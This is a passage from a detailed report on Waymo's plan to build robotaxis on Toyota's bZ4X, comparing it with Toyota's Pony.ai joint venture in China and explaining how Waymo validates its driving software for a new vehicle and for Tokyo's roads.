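Waymo says Mesa will be able to produce tens of thousands of cars a year at full capacity, but in February 2026 it wrote that the plant was only "beginning to meaningfully scale" towards that. The growth of Waymo's fleet gives a better idea of output so far. The fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 4,000 at the start of September 2026, or by nearly 1,900 a year. Mesa may have finished more cars than that, since some will have left the fleet and others were waiting to enter it. Even so, its output was probably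 much closer to 2,000 a year than to 20,000.

The plan for Mesa was to introduce an automated assembly line over time. Takaoka already has the equipment and staff of an established car plant, but it has no published record of fitting Waymo's hardware. Toyota has released pictures and a video of a bZ4X with the sensors in place, but has not said whether Takaoka built that car or engineers converted it by hand.

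### Factory integration against separate integration

Toyota will fit the driving hardware at Takaoka, the same plant that assembles the car, which is called factory integration. The Mesa plant does separate integration, fitting the hardware to cars built elsewhere, such as the Ojai.

The IONIQ 5 falls somewhere between the two. Under the plan that Waymo and Hyundai announced in 2024, Waymo's driving system goes in only after Hyundai has assembled the car in Georgia. But Hyundai does some of the most difficult preparation in the factory. The companies did not name the installation site, though Mesa is the obvious candidate because Waymo has described it as able to handle several models.

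The bZ4X will be Waymo's first car to have its sensors and computers installed on the carmaker's assembly line, according to TecStudio's *Waymo escolhe Toyota bZ4X como próximo robotáxi e muda forma de fabricar* (2026), which drew on a report in The Verge. This is a first only for Waymo, since Toyota's Chinese joint venture already builds robotaxis with Pony.ai. Toyota's own promise was slightly less specific. In English it said the whole process would happen "under one roof", and in Japanese that it would happen at the same plant, so the installation could still be done in a separate workshop beside the main line.

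A separate workshop may well be more practical at first. A large car plant commonly finishes about one car a minute on each line, and every job on the line has to keep to that pace. Even 5,000 taxis a year would be only 20 per working day, too few to justify slowing hundreds of ordinary cars. Toyota might therefore install the cables and mounts on the main line and fit the expensive sensors in the workshop. That would still be factory integration, but it would save less labour than TecStudio's description suggests.

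#### Labour and transport

TecStudio listed duplicated labour, custom brackets and an extra journey for the car as possible savings. It attributed them to the announcement, but Toyota's text does not mention them, so they may be The Verge's analysis. The savings are still reasonable, because a factory building a car for use as a taxi can leave out parts that another workshop would later remove and build the sensor mounts into the body from the start.

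Fitting the Waymo Driver at the factory saves much more shipping for cars that will serve Japan than for those bound for the United States. A car built in Aichi, fitted in Arizona and returned to Tokyo would cross the Pacific twice. With factory fitting, only the driving hardware has to make the trip. A car bound for Phoenix has to travel to Arizona anyway.

#### Quality control

Toyota should be good at doing the same job correctly thousands of times. If a sensor mount is slightly crooked at Takaoka, the people who made the body can trace the cause because they work in the same plant. At Mesa, Waymo would first have to work out whether the fault came from the carmaker, shipping or its own installation.

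But if Toyota used the wrong angle for a bracket and the checks missed it, the assembly line would repeat the fault in every car in the batch. Waymo's engineers know the sensors better than Toyota's workers do, so it would be surprising if none of them spent time at Takaoka during the first months. The companies haven't said who will approve the finished cars.

#### Speed of hardware changes

Separate integration works better when the hardware changes often. Waymo can redesign a roof unit at Mesa and put it on cars that left their factory months earlier. At Takaoka, a new sensor in a different place may require a new bumper mould or wiring changes, which Toyota has to fit around production of its ordinary cars. Waymo can avoid some of this work by keeping the same mounts and connectors when it improves the hardware attached to them.

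A stock of unfinished cars, like the Ojais waiting in Arizona, gives workers in Mesa more time to make such changes, but it also ties up money. Factory integration should prevent such a backlog as long as Toyota builds to Waymo's orders. If sensors arrive late, however, Toyota has to delay the cars or let them leave the line unfinished, which creates a backlog at Toyota instead.

#### Secrecy

Toyota is developing a self-driving system for passenger cars, so Waymo will be giving its hardware to a possible competitor. Toyota's engineers will learn where the sensors go, how Waymo mounts them and what the car has to provide. They would learn much less about the custom chip or the driving software, because the computer is sealed when they install it. In return, Waymo will learn a good deal about Toyota's steering and braking. Waymo also takes some risk of sharing its hardware at Mesa, since Magna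 supplies many other carmakers.

Installing Waymo's system separately from building the car also helps the Ojai legally, because Waymo's case under the American rule on Chinese technology depends partly on doing the installation outside China. The bZ4X doesn't have this problem, so Waymo and Toyota can combine manufacturing and installation.

#### Dependence on one line

Waymo has announced no other source of the bZ4X if an earthquake, a parts shortage or a defect stops work at Takaoka. Mesa is also a single plant, but it can switch between models when one runs short. Waymo could in principle send unfinished bZ4Xs to Mesa, but that would bring back the extra journeys that Takaoka was meant to remove. A delay of a few weeks would be tolerable with a small test fleet, but would matter more once Waymo had promised cars to both Tokyo and London.

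### Signs of trouble

Miscalibration would probably be the first problem to appear, and outsiders might not notice it. The car's computer can compare sensor readings while driving, and if the lidar and cameras keep placing the same lamp post in slightly different positions, Waymo will know that something has moved. A few such cases are normal in a large fleet, but a cluster among cars built in the same week would point to a problem at the Takaoka plant.

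Rework is easier to spot. If finished taxis pile up outside the plant, or Waymo opens a workshop in Japan to refit new cars before they enter service, factory integration isn't yet working. A repair depot alone would not be a bad sign, because Waymo needs one anyway to replace and calibrate sensors locally when a car in Tokyo gets a dented bumper.

A recall of the fitted hardware would be more serious than a software recall. Waymo can often correct software remotely, but fixing a leaking coolant joint or a weak roof mount means bringing in every affected car. The companies could also dispute who pays, since Toyota would have installed a part that Waymo designed. They have not published how they divide that responsibility.

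The best evidence of success would be how many cars leave Takaoka each month and how many enter Waymo's fleet without further work. As of early December 2026, Toyota had published neither figure and had not given a start date for production.

The hardware may also become outdated before the car wears out. Waymo says its computing power has grown 20-fold in eight years, which at a steady rate means more than sixfold in five. But a car can keep working with old hardware. Waymo introduced its fifth-generation system in 2020 and was still fitting it to Jaguars five years later, after unveiling the sixth. If new driving software no longer ran well on the old computer, Waymo would have to refit cars that had long since left Takaoka or retire them early.

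## Toyota's other bZ4X robotaxi, built with Pony.ai in China

Toyota already builds a robotaxi version of the bZ4X in China with Pony.ai, a self-driving company based in Guangzhou. By mid-November 2026, before Waymo's version had driven without a human, the Chinese car was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It is the best guide to how fast Toyota can turn a bZ4X into a working taxi. Toyota is therefore automating the same model with two rival companies while developing its own driving system.

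### From investor to manufacturer

James Peng and Tiancheng Lou founded Pony.ai in 2016 after leaving the Chinese internet company Baidu. Both had earlier worked at Google, where Lou, in his last year, joined the self-driving unit that became Waymo.

Toyota invested $400 million in Pony.ai in February 2020, as Ding reported in *China's Pony.ai Secures $400 Million from Toyota to Develop Driverless Cars* (2020). That was most of a $462 million funding round. Orrick (2020), the law firm that advised Toyota, called the investment the carmaker's biggest in a self-driving company based in China. The two companies later developed Pony.ai's sixth-generation robotaxi, which began carrying the public in July 2023. By August 2023, Pony.ai had a fleet of 200 Toyota and Lexus cars in four cities, according to Just Auto's *Companies announce robotaxi JV*.

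In August 2023 Toyota's Chinese arm and GAC Toyota agreed to form a joint venture with Pony.ai. Toyota and the Chinese company GAC each own half of GAC Toyota, a carmaker, according to Electrek. The partners planned to set up the venture that year and invest more than 1 billion yuan (about $139 million), Laoyaoba reported. GAC Toyota would build the electric cars, Toyota would supply the backup systems they need to run without a driver, and Pony.ai would supply the driving system.

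The venture, Zhuifeng Intelligent Technology, started in spring 2024, a few months late. Its registered capital is 798 million yuan according to MarkLines' *JV among GAC Toyota, Toyota China, and Pony.ai established*, but over 1 billion according to China Daily's *Pony.ai's JV with Toyota to spur robotaxi development*. The larger figure may be the total planned investment, which can exceed a Chinese company's registered capital.

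Pony.ai gave the terms in its 2025 annual report, filed in Hong Kong as an *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). Pony.ai owns half of the venture, and Toyota and GAC Toyota together own the other half. The venture owns the taxis and leases them to Pony.ai for a fee that depends partly on how many Pony.ai takes. The partners share any profit in proportion to the capital they paid in. Pony.ai did not say how Toyota and GAC Toyota divide their half, but Toyota owns half of GAC Toyota, so Toyota's economic interest in the venture must be between 25% and 50%.

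Toyota therefore shares the risk that the cars stand idle. Besides profit, it gets royalty-free use of any new intellectual property that builds on what the partners brought to the venture. The venture owns this property, but the other partners and all the partners' affiliates may also use it without paying royalties. If the venture's engineers improve the backup brakes of the Chinese bZ4X, Toyota could presumably use the improvement in other cars, and Pony.ai could use it too, perhaps with another carmaker.

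The size of Toyota's stake in Pony.ai itself is less certain. In April 2026, Pony.ai listed Toyota as holding 42.5 million shares, or 9.8% of the total. Those shares carry 3.6% of the votes, because the founders' shares have ten votes each. But Pony.ai took the share count from a February 2025 Toyota filing, and the data service Quiver Quantitative shows Toyota removing the same number of shares from its portfolio in the last quarter of 2025.

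Toyota may have sold them, or it may have moved them from the American market to Hong Kong, where Pony.ai listed its shares in November 2025. That move could remove the holding from American data without a sale. Takeo Hamada, an executive at Toyota's Chinese arm, was still on Pony.ai's board in November 2026, which is consistent with Toyota still owning a stake but doesn't prove it.

### How many cars are on the road

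Pony.ai showed the bZ4X robotaxi at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025, alongside robotaxis based on the Arcfox Alpha T5 from the Chinese carmaker BAIC and the Aion V from GAC. Production of all three was due to start later that year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). The first production Toyotas left GAC Toyota's line in Guangzhou slightly late, in February 2026, as IAA Mobility reported in *Toyota and Pony.ai Launch Mass Production of the bZ4X Robotaxi* (2026).

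The companies planned to build more than 1,000 bZ4X robotaxis in 2026 and introduce them gradually in China's Tier 1 cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen), according to a press release carried by AAP (2026). MarkLines had already given 1,000 cars as the venture's first phase when it was founded. In March 2026, Pony.ai wrote in *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* (2026) that it had "secured" 1,000 bZ4Xs for the year. This suggests a firm allocation, but GAC Toyota may not have built the cars by then.

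How many it has built since is unclear, because Pony.ai's fleet figures combine all its models. They are:

- 1,446 robotaxis produced by 25 March 2026;

- 1,975 in the fleet according to *PONY AI Inc. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026), published in August;

- 2,768 in the fleet on 30 September, according to Pony.ai's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its results for the third quarter.

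The fleet therefore grew by about 1,300 cars in six months. That growth could include all 1,000 Toyotas or only a few hundred, because it also includes BAIC and GAC cars. Pony.ai needed 732 more robotaxis in the last quarter to reach its year-end target of 3,500. It had added 793 since its previous count, so the target looked achievable even with fewer than 1,000 Toyotas.

On 18 November 2026, Pony.ai wrote that all three of its seventh-generation models, including the bZ4X, were in fully driverless commercial operation. This may not apply to every car or city, and Pony.ai did not list the cities where the bZ4X runs.

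Pony.ai's overall service covers the four Tier 1 cities. In Guangzhou it joined two zones into one operating area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, and in Shenzhen it served the airport without safety drivers. In Shanghai it added newly licensed driverless cars to its operation in the Pudong district. It also began deploying cars in Hangzhou, Chongqing and the Hengqin district of Zhuhai. The bZ4X is most likely in some of the Tier 1 cities, since those were in the plan.

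Pony.ai could add a new model so quickly partly because it already had its permits. Each Tier 1 city issues one set of permits for cars with a safety driver and another for cars without one. Within each set, a company first gets permission to test, then to carry the public for free, and finally to charge fares. There are six permits per city and 24 across the four cities, and Pony.ai had obtained all of them by the end of 2025, before the first production Toyota was built.

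The Chinese programme gives a rough idea of how long the Waymo version might take. In March 2026, 11 months after showing the bZ4X in Shanghai, Pony.ai still described its commercial launch as a "future commercial launch". Eight months later the car was in driverless paid service. If Waymo's version keeps the same pace from October 2026, when Toyota published pictures of it, driverless paid rides would start between autumn 2027 and late spring 2028.

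Waymo will probably need longer than Pony.ai did. Pony.ai had already run its new system on the other two models and held the permits it needed. Waymo has never run a driverless service in Japan and still needs permission to do so. But Toyota has now adapted this model once, and some of that work may carry over.

### Pony.ai's seventh-generation system

Pony.ai calls its driving system the Virtual Driver. Like Waymo's, it combines cameras, lidar and radar. The seventh generation has 27 sensors, made up of 14 cameras, nine lidars and four radars. Waymo's sixth generation has 23, made up of 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars.

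Pony.ai puts its lidars on the roof and sides of the car, and says the system can detect objects up to 650 metres away, compared with Waymo's 500. These ranges are hard to compare because neither company has said what object its figure refers to, and a lidar can detect a reflective road sign from much further away than a person in a dark coat. The number of sensors isn't a good measure of quality either, because Waymo cut its own number as its cameras improved.

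The Virtual Driver also has four microphones, collision sensors and two "wade sensors", which presumably detect deep water on the road. Satellite positioning and motion sensors help the car locate itself on a detailed map.

Pony.ai designed the car's computer itself but built it around Orin, a processor that the American company NVIDIA makes for vehicles. Waymo designed its own chip, though it also names NVIDIA as a partner. A shortage at NVIDIA could therefore delay both versions of the bZ4X.

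The processors in Pony.ai's computer monitor each other and can take over from one another, and a second power supply starts if the first fails. After an ordinary fault, the car drives to a safe place in a restricted mode, using separate backup sensors and computing, while after a critical fault it at least stops in its lane without hitting anything. Stopping in the lane is much worse for other traffic, but Pony.ai did not say how often it happens.

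When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, such as a temporary road closure, Pony.ai's remote assistance staff can suggest another route or tell the car to pull over, but they can't steer or brake. Each of them watches several cars at once.

Pony.ai says the hardware costs 70% less than the previous generation, Shanghai Municipal Government reported in April 2025. Without a price, it is impossible to tell whether the system is cheaper than Waymo's. Part of the saving comes from automotive-grade parts, which suppliers mass-produce to withstand heat, vibration and water. The system is designed to last ten years or 600,000 km. At the 215 km a day estimated earlier for a Waymo taxi, it would reach that distance in about seven and a half years.

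The partners were already planning for *qianzhuang* mass production, Chinese for fitting equipment before a car leaves the factory, in their 2023 agreement. Pony.ai describes the sensors on its current cars as factory-installed. Takaoka will therefore be the second place where Toyota fits a complete Level 4 system to a new bZ4X.

Toyota will probably reuse at least some of the Guangzhou cars' backup design for Waymo, since it has already supplied backup systems for driverless operation on the same model. Some parts will still differ, because the steering equipment is on the other side of the car and Waymo's computer may need different connections.

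### The two programmes compared

Each car's steering side in this table depends on where it will drive first, because traffic keeps left in Japan and Britain and right in mainland China.

| | With Waymo | With Pony.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's home country | United States | China |
| Plant | Takaoka, Toyota City | GAC Toyota, Guangzhou |
| Steering side | Right, for Japan and Britain | Left |
| Volume | No figure | More than 1,000 planned for 2026; number built not published |
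| Market | Japan, then Britain and other Waymo markets | China's Tier 1 cities |
| Operator | Waymo | Pony.ai |
| Owner of the cars | Not disclosed | The joint venture |
| Status in late 2026 | Announced; first operations due in 2027 | In driverless paid service |
| Toyota's financial stake | None announced | A share of the joint venture, and 9.8% of Pony.ai according to a filing from February 2025 |

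The biggest difference may be how Toyota gets paid. In China it has a share of the business that owns the taxis, so it can earn money for as long as they run. Toyota and Waymo have published nothing to show that Toyota earns more than the sale price of each car, although unpublished terms could include longer-term payments.

### Why Toyota runs both

Toyota has explained each partnership separately. In 2023 Tatsuro Ueda, then head of its Chinese business, said China's car market was developing at unprecedented speed and that electric and intelligent cars were its future. He called the joint venture a step in Toyota's "Chinese-style succession and evolution", Just Auto reported. In October 2026 Nakajima, Toyota's executive vice president, gave a more general reason for working with Waymo, saying that "No single company can achieve the goal of zero traffic accidents alone". Toyota did not mention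 Pony.ai in that announcement.

Toyota probably has two partners for the same car partly because it committed to them at different times, rather than choosing both in 2026. It invested in Pony.ai five years before its first agreement with Waymo, and agreed to the joint venture well before the American rule on Chinese technology in cars took effect in March 2025. By the time it settled on the bZ4X with Waymo, the Chinese version was already in production, and dropping it would have wasted the work.

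#### Rules on foreign technology

The American rule gives Toyota a good reason to have a partner other than Pony.ai. Pony.ai has its headquarters and nearly all its operations in China, and its small American staff works mainly on research. A bZ4X with Pony.ai's Virtual Driver would almost certainly fall under the ban on driving software from Chinese-controlled companies.

But the American rule does not explain why Toyota is starting with Waymo in Japan and Britain, because the rule does not apply in either country. Pony.ai is also already active in Britain. In November 2026 it reported testing on roads in Manchester and preparing to deploy cars there and in London. Waymo's position in Japan better explains the Japanese part of the plan. Waymo was already testing in Tokyo with a local taxi company, whereas Pony.ai did not include Japan when it listed its foreign markets in April 2026.

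Chinese rules make it hard for Toyota to use Waymo in China, although the country officially encourages foreign investment in developing automated driving, as Pony.ai told its investors. Chinese law reserves detailed road mapping for licensed domestic companies and restricts the export of important data that cars collect. Waymo relies on detailed maps and learns from the driving of its whole fleet, so it would need a Chinese partner and probably a separate data operation. It has announced no plan to enter China.

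Toyota would therefore need at least two driving systems to sell robotaxis in both China and the United States. Toyota has not given this as its reason for running two programmes, but it is the possible reason with the most evidence.

#### Two suppliers

Toyota may also want to avoid depending on one technology company. If Waymo decided to buy only from Hyundai, Toyota would still have a robotaxi business in China. This protection is limited because Toyota could not immediately put Pony.ai's computer into a Tokyo taxi. The sensors sit in different places, and the new combination of car and software would need its own validation and permits.

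Having two partners lets Toyota compare them. Its engineers can see which backup parts wear out first after a year of taxi work in Guangzhou and use stronger ones at Takaoka. They have to be more careful with what they learn about each driving system, since Waymo is unlikely to want details of its hardware to reach Pony.ai, which has a Toyota executive on its board. Toyota and Waymo have not said how they will keep the two projects separate.

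Neither Waymo nor Pony.ai relies on Toyota alone. Waymo has three other vehicle models. The 1,000 planned bZ4Xs would make up less than a third of the 3,500 robotaxis that Pony.ai wants by the end of 2026. Pony.ai also plans to work with BAIC and GAC on cars for foreign markets, and did not mention Toyota as part of that plan.

If Waymo and Pony.ai both carry out their plans, Waymo's Toyotas could still compete for passengers in London with Pony.ai cars from another manufacturer. As a supplier of Waymo's cars, Toyota would want Waymo to win, but it would also gain a little from Pony.ai's success if it has kept its Pony.ai shares.

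### Toyota's own system

Toyota is also developing its own self-driving technology. It plans to start making passenger cars with a self-driving system in 2028, using artificial intelligence developed in-house, according to Jiji Press. Jiji did not give the model, price, country or level of automation.

The level of automation matters most, because many carmakers use "self-driving" loosely for systems that steer and brake while the driver watches the road, which is Level 2 on the SAE scale. A Level 2 Toyota in 2028 would compete with Tesla and the Chinese brands for private buyers, but not with Waymo, because it could not carry passengers without a driver. A Level 4 system that worked across a whole city could eventually replace the Waymo Driver in Toyota's own taxis.

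The lower level is much more likely at first. Waymo took about a decade to go from its first test cars to a public driverless service, and Toyota has no driverless service of its own to learn from. Level 4 is also harder to achieve in a private car than in a taxi, because a taxi company can keep its cars inside a mapped area, clean the sensors every night and withdraw the whole fleet in a snowstorm. A private owner expects to drive to the mountains in winter and may not notice that a sensor is dirty.

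Woven by Toyota would be the obvious company to develop the 2028 system, though Jiji did not name it. In *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (2025), Woven described its strength as connecting advanced technology with the demands of mass production. That skill is useful for both Waymo's software and Woven's own, so the company could work on both. Doing so would put Woven in an awkward position, because Toyota would need Waymo's system less as Woven's improved.

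Toyota is also studying how cars can work with traffic infrastructure, which Nakajima said it would pursue "in parallel" with the Waymo partnership. For example, a roadside sensor could warn a car about a child hidden from its cameras behind a parked lorry. Waymo's cars have to drive safely where no such equipment exists, so it would only supplement their system.

#### The talks about privately owned cars

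Toyota and Waymo are still discussing automated driving for private Toyotas, but the plan for 2028 makes it less clear what Waymo would contribute. They could divide the work by level of automation, with Toyota's system assisting drivers in ordinary models and Waymo's system driving a few expensive ones without help. They could also divide it by country, with Waymo's technology going into cars for American cities where Waymo already has maps and experience. Or Toyota might take only some parts, such as Waymo's simulation tools or near-miss data, and build the rest itself.

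The companies have not said which of these they have in mind. The last would probably be the cheapest, because a buyer would not pay for 23 sensors and a liquid-cooled computer in the boot.

Pony.ai also sells driving technology for private cars, but there is little sign that Toyota is buying much of it. Pony.ai earned about $612,000 from engineering services for Toyota in 2023 and only $75,000 in 2025. It sold more to their joint venture, $1.1 million, but the venture's business is robotaxis.

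Toyota's own system and the Waymo deal should complement each other for the next few years, because Toyota needs something to sell to private drivers in 2028 and Waymo needs cars it can run as taxis in 2027. They would conflict later if Toyota's system reached Level 4. Toyota would then have to choose between continuing to supply Waymo and competing with it by running its own taxis, and it would know from its Chinese venture how a robotaxi fleet earns money. An early sign of this conflict would be Toyota or Woven applying to test its own system without a safety driver.

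## Preparing the software for a new car and for Japanese roads

The bZ4X programme changes both the car that Waymo's software controls and the country it drives in. Until now Waymo has mostly changed one at a time, introducing the Ojai and the IONIQ 5 on American roads and taking its existing Jaguars to Tokyo and London. The tests planned for 2027 will combine a new car with a country where Waymo has never driven without a human. They will probably also bring newer sensors to Tokyo than the Jaguars have.

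### How the software drives

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model, with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar readings into a picture of the objects around the car. The slow part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane. Another component uses both parts to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

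The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller one to imitate it. A separate onboard program then checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of the onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this check is needed because even the best AI models still "hallucinate" and a car can't undo a mistake by trying again.

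The new car changes the physical limits used in this check, and the move to Japan changes the laws. In Phoenix, a car may usually turn right at a red light after stopping. In Tokyo, where traffic keeps left, the equivalent is a left turn on red, which is normally illegal.

### The new car

Waymo says it can rearrange the sensors and "generalize our AI" to suit each vehicle, but it has published little about how it does this. Some of the work is needed because the cars differ.

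Sensors mounted in new places record the same street from different angles and have different blind spots close to the bodywork. Software trained mainly on recordings from Jaguars may judge the edge of a low kerb less accurately on a Toyota. Engineers can test for this by driving past objects at measured positions, then retrain the software where it makes mistakes.

The software also needs an accurate model of how the car moves. If the bZ4X's brakes responded a tenth of a second later than the software predicted, a car travelling at 30 km/h would stop 83 cm too far forward. In a tight turn, the rear wheels follow a path inside the front wheels, by an amount that depends on the distance between the axles. A path that suits a Jaguar could therefore cause a Toyota's rear door to hit a utility pole. Waymo has to repeat its braking and steering tests with a full load of passengers, on wet roads,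 and with the main brakes or steering switched off so that the backups take over.

Predictions of other road users should need less work, since a cyclist behaves much the same whichever car is following.

Waymo's other new models give some idea of how long this preparation takes. After the Ojai went driverless in February 2026, employees rode in it for months before the public could. *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) said the first public riders would get free rides in three cities. The IONIQ 5 is a closer comparison because its driving system was already running driverless on the Ojai. In July 2026, 21 months after announcing its deal with Hyundai, Waymo was just beginning to drive the IONIQ 5 autonomously with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026). Once it drives without the specialist, outsiders will have a fair measure of how long it takes to move the system to a new car on familiar roads.

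Waymo may be able to reuse some of the Jaguars' recordings. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial camera and lidar data for simulations. It can simulate what the car would have recorded if it had taken a different route on a past drive, and it can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulated scene as Waymo's sensors would have captured it. In principle, engineers could use it to convert a Jaguar's drive through Shibuya into the data a bZ4X would have collected. Waymo has not said that it does this for the Toyota, and it would still need real recordings from the bZ4X to check the result.

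### The new country

In Japan, cars drive on the left, so drivers turn right across oncoming traffic and passengers usually get out on the left. Much of this is a mirror image of American driving, but signs and local habits differ in other ways. London also has left-hand traffic, and Awan (2026), in *Waymo tests robotaxis with a safety driver in London*, reported that autonomous tests were starting there in April 2026. What Waymo learns in London should help it in Japan, and vice versa.

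Narrow streets may be harder. Many side streets in Tokyo have no pavement, only a white line that marks off a strip for pedestrians, who step across it to get around poles and parked bicycles. A car that stopped whenever someone came within a metre would hardly move. Blind corners often have convex mirrors to help human drivers, but a lidar's laser beam can bounce off a mirror and make an object appear where there is none.

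In dense crowds, a car turning left may wait for a gap between pedestrians until the light changes. Cyclists use both the road and the pavement, and may switch between them just ahead of the car. Engadget's *NVIDIA- and Uber-backed Nuro is testing autonomous vehicles in Tokyo* quoted the head of Nuro, an American competitor, as calling Tokyo "a good pressure test".

The Japanese stop sign is a red triangle pointing down, not an octagon. A green arrow below a red light lets drivers go in its direction. Drivers must stop at railway crossings even when no train is coming. At roadworks, guards often direct traffic with glowing batons. Waymo says the slow part of its software helps interpret a police officer's hand signals. That part might also help with the guards' signals, but it is too slow to control the car directly.

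Waymo also has to train the software on the sirens of Japanese emergency vehicles. Drivers normally pull over to the left for an ambulance, but on a street five metres wide there may be no room, and it may be better to drive on to the next junction.

### The Tokyo programme since 2024

Waymo announced its Tokyo programme in December 2024 with the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and the taxi app GO. According to Waymo's *Partnering with Nihon Kotsu and GO on our first international road trip*, Nihon Kotsu would manage and service the cars, and its drivers would map parts of seven central wards: Minato, Shinjuku, Shibuya, Chiyoda, Chūō, Shinagawa and Kōtō. Waymo would use simulation to study how well its software handled the new surroundings. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Waymo also planned to train its cars on closed courses in the United States made to look like Japanese streets.

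The cars started driving in April 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reported a fleet of 25 Jaguar I-PACEs with human drivers, the first cars Waymo had used on public roads outside the United States. Nihon Kotsu crews had trained in the United States beforehand, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Moving Forward in Japan with Partners* (2025).

It is unclear when the cars began to drive themselves. In October 2025, Waymo (2025) wrote only that it had been adapting its technology and operations to the city. By 31 March 2026, Waymo had begun autonomous driving with Nihon Kotsu crew members behind the wheel (Waymo, 2026). In September, Waymo wrote that its cars had been driving autonomously under supervision "over the past year", which, taken literally, means they started in about September 2025.

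The cars still had Nihon Kotsu drivers on board in mid-September 2026, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. Waymo said then that the cars were handling narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds and that its validation was ongoing, but it gave no figures for how often the drivers had to take over.

Waymo has not published a distance for Tokyo either. If each of the 25 cars drove 100 km a day, which is only a guess, the fleet would cover about 900,000 km a year. An event that happens once every million kilometres would then occur less than once a year, so Waymo can't learn to handle rare Japanese situations from this fleet alone.

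### From the first map to an empty car

Suppose a delivery van has stopped on the left of a two-way street 5.5 metres wide, with no pavement. The van's right side is 2.2 metres from the left edge of the street, which leaves a gap of 3.3 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide can get through with about 70 cm on each side, but only if nothing is coming the other way.

At first, the Waymo can't see far enough ahead to decide whether to pass the van. If its roof lidar is five metres behind the van and 1.5 metres from the left edge of the street, the van hides the far side of the street beyond about 24 metres from its rear. Passing the van at 10 km/h takes nearly five seconds, and an oncoming car at 30 km/h covers almost 40 metres in that time. The Waymo therefore has to move to the right before deciding. Moving half a metre would extend its view to about 80 metres.

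#### Mapping

Waymo starts in a new city by making a detailed 3D map, as its spokesperson Chris Bonelli explained in KSAT's *Waymo's driverless cars begin limited service in San Antonio for invited riders* (2026). People drive the cars to collect the data for this map, which shows details such as turn-only lanes and changes in the speed limit. For the street in the example, the map would include the edges, the white line and perhaps the last place wide enough to wait, but not the van. Waymo's software uses the map alongside sensor data. Before moving on, Waymo has to show that the map matches the street and that the car can locate itself on the map.

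#### Finding local differences

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline and adjusts the software where local conditions require it. It also says the company finds fewer differences with each new city. Most of those cities were American, so Tokyo is a harder test of that claim.

Waymo's software has often passed stopped vans in San Francisco. In Tokyo it has to pass on the right, usually through a smaller gap, and an oncoming driver may stop and flash their headlights to let it through. The recordings from Nihon Kotsu's drivers should help, because they show how professionals handle such streets. Waymo has to show that it has found the important differences and that the adjusted software handles them.

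#### Simulation and closed courses

Waymo can then simulate the scene thousands of times, with rain, a cyclist coming the other way, or the van driver stepping out. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the cyclist reacts to the Waymo, because a cyclist in a replayed recording would ride on whatever the Waymo did. The van scene is hard to simulate because the two sides may take a while to settle who goes first, and Waymo says long simulations are harder to keep realistic. It built a more efficient version of its World Model for scenes such as "negotiating passage in a narrow lane".

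*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo judges the results. Engineers run the software version they want to release through a set of scenarios chosen for the operating domain, measure collisions and the risk of serious injury, and compare the totals with fixed criteria. Waymo also uses an AI model called the Critic to look for illegal, unsafe or uncomfortable driving.

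Simulation is weak at reproducing how people behave. If a simulated oncoming driver always gave way, for example, the software would look better than it is. Waymo needs enough real encounters in Tokyo to check that its simulated drivers behave like local ones.

On a closed course, engineers can park a real van and push a dummy out from behind it to check that the car brakes and steers as it did in simulation.

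#### Driving with a safety driver

The car then has to pass real vans on public roads, with a Nihon Kotsu crew member ready to take over. Waymo must show that the car can do this repeatedly without the crew member having to step in for safety. The number of takeovers alone could be misleading, because a crew member might take the wheel just to avoid holding up the car behind. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover.

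#### The readiness review

Waymo then conducts its own formal review. Its paper *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it introduces safety-relevant software updates, new areas or new vehicles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that each decision applies to a "specific configuration" of the system and a specific use. Approval for a Jaguar in Tokyo would therefore not cover a bZ4X on the same street. Waymo also needs permits from the Japanese authorities.

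#### Driving without a human

Waymo removes people from its cars gradually. In Denver, employees sat first in the driver's seat and then in the passenger seat before the vans ran empty, according to *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* (Metzger, 2026). In Miami, the first driverless rides were only for employees, The Robot Report wrote.

If a driverless car does not pass the van, nobody on board can take the wheel, and a queue may form behind the car. The service would not work well if cars needed remote assistance at every delivery van, so Waymo has to show that they can usually get past, or wait somewhere sensible, without it.

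Waymo says that driving without a human reveals problems that simulation and supervised driving cannot. As of mid-September 2026, it had not driven without a human in Japan, so its first driverless months there will be partly a test, even after a successful review.

### What the bZ4X must add in 2027

Waymo has not said how much of its Tokyo work it can transfer to the Toyota. A reasonable estimate is:

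| From the Jaguars in Tokyo | Value for the bZ4X |
|---|---|
| Map of parts of seven wards | Carries over if the Toyotas drive there |
| Japanese rules, signs and habits | Should mostly carry over |
| Recordings from fifth-generation sensors | Useful, but needs checking against the new sensors |
| Braking, steering and tight turns | Waymo must test again |
| Backup systems | Waymo must test again |
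| Readiness review | Waymo must repeat it for the new car |

The map would not help if the companies launched the bZ4X somewhere else. If they chose Toyota City, which is close to the factory and its engineers, Waymo would have to map it first.

The 2027 tests should first show that the bZ4X can do what the Jaguars already do in Tokyo. Waymo could send both models along the same streets and compare how often each brakes hard, stops unnecessarily or needs help. In the van example, the bZ4X may have to move further to the right than the Jaguar to get the same view. The sensors on its front wings might see past the van sooner, but only if they have enough range.

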